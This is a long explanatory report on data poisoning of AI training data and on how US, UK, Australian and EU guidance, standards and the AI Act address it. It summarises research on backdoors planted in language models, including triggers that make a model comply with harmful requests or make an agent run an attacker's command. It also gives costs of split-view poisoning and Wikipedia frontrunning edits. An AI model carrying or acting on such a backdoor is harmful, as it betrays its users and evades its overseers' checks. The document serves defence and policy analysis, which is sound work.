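# How governments and regulators address data poisoning of AI models

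## What data poisoning is and why it is hard to regulate

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. An attacker alters existing examples or adds new ones to make the model behave as the attacker wants or perform worse. Researchers built the first known poisoning attack in 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Governments have become concerned about poisoning because the developers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, gather most of their training text from the open web, where anyone can publish.

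Training data is the set of examples a developer uses to adjust a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Language models are first pre-trained on a very large and general collection, mostly web pages. In fine-tuning, which comes later, the developer uses smaller, chosen data to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or do one particular job. Pre-training collections are far too big for anyone to read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion parameters. Fine-tuning data is easier to inspect, but developers often collect it from large numbers of people, any of whom could tamper with it.

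*Adversarial Machine Learning* is the current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical references for industry. It defines a poisoning attack as any interference with a model during training. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data, while in model poisoning the attacker controls the model itself, for instance by publishing a ready-trained model with a hidden flaw for other companies to build on. A company therefore can't detect a poisoned model it downloaded by checking the files in its own dataset.

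Discussions of defences use two more terms. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people have done to it since. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If the publisher of a dataset releases hashes along with the files' web addresses, anyone who later downloads the files can confirm that they are the ones the publisher collected. This check detects files swapped after collection, for example by an attacker who bought an expired web domain that hosted them, but not poison that was already in a file when the publisher computed its hash.

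### What attackers want

Some attackers only want to make a model perform worse, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In an early example, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on it began to block real messages. In January, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) described a campaign with the same aim. Poison Fountain asks website owners to hide links to faulty computer code where AI companies' automated collectors will pick it up. It was unclear whether the companies could filter the code out. Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance measures usually reveal this kind of damage because the whole model gets worse.

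A backdoor is harder to spot because it is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. In a 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier mislabelled pictures with the patch but handled others normally. With a language model, the trigger may be a phrase that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Standard tests do not contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them.

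Other attackers want a model to repeat false or slanted information, such as a claim that a politician has died or that one brand of car is better than its rival. The index of attacks in NIST's taxonomy has no separate class for this. The nearest entry is targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs and which the taxonomy describes as notoriously hard to defend against. Officials who use the taxonomy therefore have a precise term for a backdoor but only an approximate one for planted falsehoods.

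Real cases of planted falsehoods are also hard to classify. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers, part of a wider effort that once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The episode shows that false text reached users through an AI product, but it is not evidence that anyone corrupted a training dataset, because AI search summaries can draw on web pages fetched when a user asks a question.

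### The 250-document study

Until late 2025, research on poisoned pre-training data mostly assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the data, typically 0.1%, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. The largest model discussed below was trained on 260 billion tokens. To control 0.1% of that, an attacker would have to place 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment, which few attackers could do.

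In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the bigger models learned from far more clean text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

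The researchers tested a simple backdoor that was supposed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To measure success, they had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable each token in a text is, so gibberish scores high. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down.

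The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The backdoor took hold once a model had trained on a certain number of poisoned documents, and the amount of clean text mixed in with them made little difference.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. That is 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, a share more than twenty times as large, but the attack was not correspondingly more effective.

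Souly and colleagues also found in smaller experiments that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion. They taught a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They also used fine-tuning to give Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly weakened the backdoor.

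The UK government helped produce this evidence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the study with the government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The paper's first author works at the AI Security Institute, as does Xander Davies, who also co-authored the NIST taxonomy. Lack of access to the research therefore does not explain the content of official rules on poisoning.

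The result has limits, some of them large. Producing gibberish is a conspicuous, low-stakes behaviour, and earlier work had found it easier to plant than behaviours such as writing insecure code. Thirteen billion parameters is also small for a current language model. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the fine-tuning that commercial models go through. When they continued pre-training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

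An attacker must also get the documents into the training set, whereas the researchers put them there themselves. Anthropic argued that this step, rather than the number of documents, had always been the attacker's main obstacle, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The company called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first and the defender can examine both the data and the model afterwards.

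### What later experiments add

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's website would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then simulated planting comments, without posting any on live sites. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of one open dataset. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page attempted that a comment would reach the dataset.

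At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. However, the estimate is based on a single filtering system, and websites may block automated posts in ways that a simulation misses. Large developers' private filters could also be stricter or looser.

The same researchers then measured how slanted comments affect a model. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of test cases, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data shrank this gap from 19 percentage points to less than 3. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning,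 while the two largest kept under 15%. For this kind of poisoning, at these model sizes, ordinary later training therefore removed most of the harm.

Backdoors seem to be more durable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token collection and pre-trained three models on it. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data in several stages to make an agent, a system that carries out commands on a user's computer. The hidden behaviour, running a command of the attacker's choosing, survived in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text that could occur in a user's own request, the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%. Success rose with model size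 for both triggers. On standard tests, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored an average of 58.5%, and the clean model scored 58.3%.

These results do not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant more dangerous behaviour. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses with the rare-string trigger. At 2,500 documents, the agent produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for the same set-up at the full dose. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than had been enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in a model three times the size. The result comes from one training run, and the two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. Still, the most likely explanation is that the dose needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do, and that 250 documents are enough only for simple behaviour.

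It is less clear why backdoors survive fine-tuning when slanted opinions fade. The measurements may explain part of the difference, because a backdoor needs to work only once in 32 tries to count as surviving, which is an easier test than shifting the model's average preference between two brands. Backdoors may also last because clean fine-tuning data seldom contains the trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn the response.

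### The regulator's difficulty

Training data can't easily be regulated like food, where a regulator can set a maximum level for a contaminant, test samples in a laboratory and trace a bad batch to its supplier. A maximum level would be of little use because poisoning 0.00016% of the data can be enough to cause some behaviours, and the amount needed for others is unknown. Vassilev and colleagues also report that cleaning methods work better when the poison makes up a relatively large part of the data, which makes small amounts harder to remove.

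An inspector who tests the finished model without knowing the backdoor's trigger will see normal behaviour, and the number of possible triggers is practically unlimited. NIST also cites a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. A developer can honestly report that it looked for backdoors and found none, but it cannot prove with present methods that none exist, so no developer could comply with a rule that required such proof.

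Tracing the supplier of poisoned data is also hard. A poisoned comment may pass through a website owner, an archive, a dataset's curators and another developer's model before it reaches the company that sells the final model. Most of these parties have no contract with one another, and the attacker may be anonymous and abroad. In practice, official duties therefore fall on the organisations that develop and use models, and cover keeping provenance records, checking hashes, filtering data, testing, and monitoring the system once it is in use.

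The force of such a duty depends on the kind of document that contains it. Binding law creates obligations that an authority or a court can enforce, usually with penalties. A technical standard is a detailed specification agreed through a standards body. Companies can often choose whether to follow a standard, but a law may require or reward doing so. European Union law, for example, presumes that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the matching legal duty. Guidance recommends good practice but is not binding. The NIST taxonomy is guidance, and a footnote in it states that it does not have the force of law.

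## Security guidance from the United States, the United Kingdom and their partners

Most of what security agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom and allied countries have published on data poisoning is guidance, like the NIST taxonomy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 21 other agencies. These included the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and counterparts in France, Germany, Japan, Israel, Nigeria and Chile. The signatories came from 18 countries. Contributors included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Later documents build on the Guidelines.

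The agencies divided their advice into four stages of an AI system's life. In secure design, developers work out who might attack the system and how. Secure development covers suppliers and record-keeping, secure deployment covers protecting the finished model, and secure operation and maintenance covers monitoring and updates.

The guidance uses the term "data poisoning" once, in a passing definition that also covers corrupted user feedback, but several of its recommendations are relevant to the problem. It recommends that developers check and clean data before training on it, record where the data came from, and share cryptographic hashes of models and datasets as soon as training ends. Developers should treat another company's model as untrusted code, scanning it and running it in isolation. They should also hold suppliers to the standards they already apply to other software and, for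 mission-critical systems, have an alternative ready in case a supplier does not meet those standards.

None of this guidance specifies what a developer should look for in trillions of words of web text. SiliconANGLE, in *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023), called the Guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions", which is a fair description of their advice on poisoning. The Guidelines are more substantial on responsibility. NCSC and its partners argue that users rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks in a system they buy, so the companies that supply AI components should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain. Suppliers should tell customers about any risks they can't remove.

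### Three kinds of web data

The NSA's *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK, is far more specific. Its intended readers are mainly organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, not the laboratories that train the largest models. Yet it includes some advice that only a dataset's publisher or a model's developer could follow.

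The agencies treat web data as three separate problems, depending on how the developer obtains it. The first is the curated dataset, such as LAION-2B or COYO-700M, which lists a web address and a caption for each image. Users download the images from those addresses, perhaps years later, when some of the domains will have expired. Whoever buys an expired domain can replace the original image with a different one. Researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later downloader see different content at the same address. According to the NSA and its partners, gaining enough control for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some.

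They recommend including a hash for every item on the list. The downloader recomputes the hash and discards any file that doesn't match. They also advise curators to recheck the addresses from time to time and remove or flag entries that have changed.

The $60 and $1,000 figures come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) and cover the price of buying domain names, not of a successful attack on a model. In 2022 the researchers checked every domain in ten image datasets, found which had expired and were for sale, and calculated how many images an attacker could control with a given budget. For $1,000 an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 75,000 of the 747 million images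 in COYO-700M. The researchers chose 0.01% because earlier attacks on models trained with similar data had often needed no more.

They also confirmed that poisoning a tiny share of the data could do harm. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million images for each target, then trained an image-recognition model on the altered dataset. The model gave six of the ten target pictures the attacker's chosen label. In a second test, a safety filter that relied on the model flagged about nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe.

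The researchers bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests to find out whether people still downloaded the old lists. They served only error messages, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already used the method and found none.

Curators have since fixed part of the problem. In the version of their paper accepted for a 2024 security conference, Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M and the LAION-2B sets, now had image hashes. The researchers had also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. COYO-700M, the agencies' example of a $60 target, was not among the six. Its publishers supply a perceptual hash, a looser fingerprint that tolerates resizing but can be deliberately matched by an attacker. Three large datasets released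 after the study first appeared had no hashes.

Uptake has been slow partly because strict checking discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of one dataset of 3.3 million images with what the same addresses served in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had presumably resized or re-encoded most of the others, but a downloader who followed the agencies' advice would keep only a third of the dataset. LAION-400M's publishers made their hashes optional for this reason.

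The agencies use Wikipedia as their example of the second kind, the collected dataset. Developers download a snapshot, which Wikipedia makes twice a month at known times, rather than crawling the live encyclopedia. In frontrunning poisoning, someone makes a malicious edit shortly before the snapshot, so the edit stays in the copy even if volunteers undo it within minutes. The NSA and its partners warn that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

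The 6.5% figure also comes from Carlini and colleagues, who estimated it without editing any articles. They measured how closely an outsider could predict when the snapshot process would reach a given article (usually to within half an hour) and how long editors had taken to undo past vandalism (more than an hour in about a third of cases). From these they calculated that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits to English articles would survive into the snapshot. They made cautious assumptions about timing and allowed only one attempt per article, but they left out the rate limits and account blocks that would stop anyone from vandalising pages on that scale. "As much as 6.5%" is therefore misleading, because a persistent attacker might do better on a few chosen articles and nobody is likely to poison 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia. Many other language editions looked more exposed, with a median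 of 8.2% and a high of 25.3%. The researchers did not train a model on a poisoned snapshot, so they did not measure the effect on a language model.

Two changes to the snapshots would help. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order, an attacker would not know when to make a malicious edit and would have to keep it in place throughout the process. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a random order spread over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles, given that editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could freeze the text and let trusted moderators review recent edits before publishing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

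Both remedies depend on a person noticing the edit, and the NSA and its partners concede that subtle changes that look valid to a reviewer but affect what a model learns are harder to stop. The organisations they were writing for also cannot apply either remedy themselves. The agencies advise these organisations to use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified, but do not say who that party might be. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published their paper, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

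The agencies have the least to offer on the third kind, the raw web crawl, which matters most for language models. A hash is useful only for comparing a file with a trusted version, and crawled pages have none because nobody has reviewed them. A large change isn't a reliable sign of tampering either, because honest website owners often rewrite their pages completely. The agencies instead suggest relying on consensus, which means trusting an item only when many websites carry it, such as an image that appears with the same caption on many sites. An attacker would then have to corrupt all those sites rather than one.

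Requiring content to appear on several websites probably works better for images than for text, because much web text appears in only one place and developers would lose a great deal of it. The rule also does not take into account who wrote the content. Graf and colleagues' simulation of planted comments suggests how one person with automated posting could create false agreement across thousands of unrelated sites. Carlini and colleagues, who proposed the idea, left the details to future work. The agencies say that an organisation without the resources to vet crawled data should not use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

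### How well the advice holds up

Hashes stop split-view poisoning if the curator computes them when first seeing each image, because they expose any later swap. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000, because the publishers had taken nearly a year to collect the list. Hashes computed that day would match whatever a domain's new owner had put there.

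The NSA and its partners also recommend adding clean data, including slightly varied copies of existing examples, to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them, provided the poisoned samples are few. Later that year, Souly and colleagues found that a few poisoned samples can create a simple backdoor regardless of the amount of clean text. The agencies issued their guidance in May, before that finding, but they cite Carlini and colleagues, whose attack had already worked with 1,000 images in 400 million.

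The advice appears under the heading of inaccurate information, where it makes more sense than it does for backdoors. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded after further training on clean data. But the guidance does not warn readers that the two problems differ.

The agencies also suggest a way to distinguish an attack on a system already in use from the natural drift in a model's accuracy as the world moves away from its training data. Gradual change points to drift, and abrupt, dramatic change to an attacker. This test might catch crude sabotage of a system that keeps learning, but a model that already had a backdoor when it was deployed will show no change until someone uses the trigger. Slow poisoning, for example through user feedback, could also look like drift. The 2023 Guidelines gave safer advice, telling operators to watch for both sudden and gradual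 changes.

The agencies urge organisations that can't inspect the data themselves to consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to formally certify that their products are free from "known compromised data". They also acknowledge that filtering out malicious data at web scale is still a research problem and "a best-effort endeavor", and that they cannot prescribe precise methods for it.

The word "known" makes the two statements consistent, but it also weakens the certificate, because a supplier that barely looked could sign as honestly as one that looked hard. The same document less prominently asks suppliers to describe their filtering and provide evidence that it works, such as test results. This request is more useful because a buyer could compare the evidence between suppliers, but the agencies say only that suppliers should "ideally" provide it.

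Advice that security engineers consider obvious is still worth repeating when dataset publishers don't follow it, especially to customers who can refuse to buy. Reviewers of the paper by Carlini and colleagues complained that the attack worked only where standard integrity checks were missing. The researchers replied that this was true of every large dataset released in the previous decade.

The agencies also sensibly concentrate on the step where poisoned text enters the training set. If Anthropic is right that this step is the attacker's main obstacle, then making it harder is worthwhile even when nobody can find the poison afterwards. Hash checks don't stop someone from publishing a new web page and hoping a crawler picks it up, but they do block a cheap attack that relied on knowing in advance which addresses developers would download.

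### From guidance to a European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, builds on the 2023 Guidelines and assumes that some poisoned data will get into training. It says that discovery of poisoned data is "likely to occur after training (if at all)". Developers who train on public data must therefore document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The record should include the address of each scraped page and the date and time of collection.

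These records work like the batch numbers manufacturers use to recall products. If a researcher reports that someone bought a domain in March and served poisoned files from it until June, a developer with good records can check whether it collected anything from that domain in those months. This works only if someone discovers and publicises the attack, and the developer still has to work out whether the poison had any effect. Nobody can verify that a web-scale dataset is clean, but an auditor can easily check that the records exist.

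The UK government also expects developers to tell the organisations that run their systems about any threat they could not resolve, and to release hashes of the model components they pass on. Customers can use the hashes to check whether anyone altered a model file in transit.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three European standards bodies that the EU recognises, published a version of the Code as a technical specification in April 2025. This became a full European standard in December, as ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). ETSI kept the provisions on poisoned public data word for word, and a companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Wired-Gov reported that the UK planned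 to update its Code to match.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The NSA, the NCSC and agencies in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea endorsed it. The guidance is more careful than the May document to warn readers about the limits of hashes and about dormant backdoors. The Centre says prevention is often more effective than detection, and recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems until it has passed automated tests. It also matches the risks it describes to codes in the NIST taxonomy, so readers can look up the corresponding attacks.

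The Centre is less careful about evidence. It states that "joint reporting on AI data security" confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data. If that reporting is the May 2025 document, the claim is weakly supported, because the NSA and its partners describe poisoning methods and their prices but no actual case.

None of these documents is legally binding on companies on its own. The UK Code uses "shall" for its requirements, but the code is voluntary. ETSI's deadlines applied to national standards bodies, not developers. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EVS, 2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard, which suggests that following it does not bring the presumption of legal compliance that a harmonised standard would.

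The US Department of Justice's guidance on corporate use of AI, issued on December 3, 2026, also "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular testing method or record-keeping (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Prosecutors may still give a company credit for a risk-based compliance programme, even if it failed to prevent misconduct. A contract is the most direct way to make the advice on poisoning enforceable. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends writing security requirements into agreements with AI suppliers, which gives the customer a legal claim if the supplier ignores them.

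## Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike the British and American guidance, and it names data poisoning as an attack that companies must guard against. It covers only high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and systems in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

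### The wording of paragraph 5

Paragraph 5 of the official text, published online as the European Commission's *Article 15*, contains the rules on poisoning. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, output or performance. Resilience is a matter of degree, so a successful attack does not by itself show that the provider broke the law. The provider's technical measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Software that helps doctors find tumours would presumably need stronger protection than software that ranks applicants for evening classes.

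Paragraph 5 then lists particular attacks and requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. Article 15 does not define these five verbs. For poisoning, prevention could mean choosing trusted data sources and checking hashes, and detection could mean screening the data and testing the trained model. A provider that found poisoned data might respond by withdrawing the model, then resolve the problem by removing the data and retraining. Controlling an attack could mean limiting the damage, for example by not letting the system make final decisions on its own.

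Article 15 lists data poisoning and model poisoning separately, and describes model poisoning as an attack on "pre-trained components used in training". A company that builds on somebody else's model therefore has a duty to consider poisoning even if it collects no web data.

Data poisoning and model poisoning can overlap. If a developer trains a model on web pages that contain a backdoor, that is data poisoning. A company that later builds on the model receives a poisoned component, even though nobody tampered with the model file. Article 15 probably covers this as model poisoning, because it does not require an attacker to manipulate the component in any particular way.

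"Where appropriate" lets the provider decide which attacks are relevant to its system and which measures are worth taking. A provider that trains only on its own customers' records could reasonably ignore split-view poisoning. Another might argue that searching a downloaded model for backdoors is not appropriate because no reliable method exists. That provider would have to defend its choice in its technical documentation, but Article 15 gives an inspector no standard for judging it. The paragraph that requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity.

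### People who edit public web pages

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and website owners can largely write what they like on their own pages. Somebody who adds poisoned data in either place may therefore have permission to change the page, but the provider never gave them permission to change the AI system. Whether they are an "unauthorised third party" depends on which of these permissions the phrase refers to.

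Permission to change the AI system fits the sentence better, since it describes attempts to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Recital 76, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, refers instead to "malicious third parties". Recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles. The recital's wording would cover somebody who edits Wikipedia to plant a backdoor, but not somebody who makes an honest mistake. The website owners who joined Poison Fountain are a harder case, because they want to damage AI models but put the faulty code only on their own sites, where AI companies chose to collect it.

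Neither Article 15 nor recital 76 defines these phrases. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which would be the obvious place to define the phrases.

Whether an attacker was entitled to edit a web page makes little difference to what a provider should do beforehand. The list of attacks in paragraph 5 covers attempts to manipulate training data without specifying who makes them, and a provider can rarely find out who wrote a page or why. The question could matter more after an attack, if a provider argued that it had no duty to resist someone who was entitled to edit the page.

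### Dates, checks and fines

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

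Some systems will be exempt from the duty even after those dates. If a provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether retraining on new data would count as such a change, which matters a great deal for poisoning.

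Most providers of Annex III systems will check their own compliance. They must carry out a conformity assessment before selling the system and write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. According to the Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that an outside body may have to assess. Annex I products follow the procedure in their sector's law, which may involve an outside body.

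National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules once a system is on sale. The Commission's AI Office takes over if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose AI model it is built on (a model that can do many different tasks and that developers can build into many systems). Exceptions include Annex I products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its data and records, and order it to explain how its system works. Investigators could use these powers to compare a report of poisoned web pages with the company's own data-collection records.

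Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties for a high-risk system faces a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extends this rule to slightly larger firms.

### How the duty could become testable

CEN and CENELEC, the two EU-recognised standards bodies besides ETSI, are trying to turn paragraph 5 into requirements that an assessor can check. *prEN 18282*, a draft by their joint committee, CEN/CLC/JTC 21, went out for comment in May 2026. Germany's national standards body, DIN (2026), accepted comments until 15 July. The forecast publication date in the catalogue entry is 12 January 2027.

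Providers will gain a presumption of compliance only if the Commission also cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. The first AI Act standard cited there, in October, was about quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

The draft has separate clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning, each divided by the five verbs. Other clauses cover "poisoning resistance testing" and acceptance criteria. CEN/CLC/JTC 21 promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but the free preview contains only the headings of these clauses. DIN charges from €149.80 for the full draft. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November the ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission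 to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent.

The draft's definitions are public, and some cover more than the Act does. Its definition of data poisoning includes corrupting data that a system retrieves while answering a question, which would cover false web pages that reach users through an AI search summary. Its definition of model poisoning includes interference with the training process as well as with ready-made components. The draft is unclear about who counts as an attacker, because its introduction refers to "unauthorized" third parties while its definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious" ones.

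It also allows a provider that cannot reasonably use a particular technique to substitute another measure, if the provider justifies the choice in its documentation. The committee adds that its measures do not guarantee protection against every attack.

Providers may also be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for software and connected devices. A high-risk AI system covered by both laws qualifies if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and the manufacturer's formal declaration of conformity covers the protection that Article 15 requires. The provider must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements separately. The Cyber Resilience Act route applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman, nine days after Article 15 starts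 to apply to Annex III systems.

Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), argues that the Cyber Resilience Act gives technical content to the AI Act's open-ended term "cybersecurity". This is true of ordinary software security but much less so of poisoning, because the Cyber Resilience Act requires products to be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, and a dormant backdoor is by definition not known. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, manufacturers that comply through the Cyber Resilience Act should consider data poisoning in their risk assessment, but the recital does not explain how.

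### Is the flexibility a strength?

The 250-document study is a good argument for flexible wording. If legislators had written a numerical limit into the Act in 2024, they would probably have chosen a percentage of the training data, a measure that the study undermined the following year. The standards committee similarly notes in its draft that security techniques for AI are still changing and are more mature for some types of system than for others.

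The objection is that a provider cannot know in advance how much protection is enough, and an authority will struggle to prove that a provider did too little. Legislators' reasons for the Omnibus support this objection. They acknowledged that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and called for timely guidance and standards to reduce the risk of national authorities interpreting the rules differently.

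The wording of Article 15 seems reasonable for a law, provided that the standard contains a test that a provider can fail, even if passing it does not prove that a model has no backdoors. An assessor could, for example, have a trusted team plant harmless backdoors in copies of a model and count how many the provider's checks find. This would not show much about how well the checks find unfamiliar kinds of attack, but it would distinguish a provider that looks carefully from one that hardly looks. Without such a test, authorities will mostly be limited to penalising providers that did nothing or kept no records.

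### General-purpose models

Article 15 applies to AI systems with high-risk uses, but poisoned web text usually enters a general-purpose model during pre-training, before anyone has decided what to use the model for. The Act's separate rules for developers of these models have no equivalent of paragraph 5.

Article 53 requires developers to document their models, including where the training data came from, how they cleaned it and what they did to detect unsuitable sources. Those records would help an investigator trace poisoned data. However, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy.

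Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by simulating attacks. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The recital on these duties lists dangers such as cyberattacks in general, model leaks, unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft, but it does not list poisoned training data.

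The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance, has a similar emphasis. Its security commitment mainly covers stopping people from stealing or releasing a model's parameters, and covers corrupted training data much less by comparison. These measures would do nothing about a poisoned web page, because the attacker doesn't need to break into the developer's network. The testing duty is more promising, because a backdoor that disabled a powerful model's safeguards could itself be a systemic risk, which would give the developer a reason to look for one.

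### Example: a recruitment tool

Suppose a small company downloads an open general-purpose model, too small to count as a systemic risk, fine-tunes it on past job applications, and sells it as a tool for ranking CVs. Unknown to everyone, a backdoor from pre-training makes the model give a high rating to any CV that contains a certain phrase.

The company is the provider of a high-risk system, because employment is an Annex III use. This is true even though it built on an open model, because the Act's exemption for open-source AI does not cover high-risk systems, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The company must therefore ensure the quality of its fine-tuning data, take appropriate measures against poisoning and document those measures. It then assesses its own compliance.

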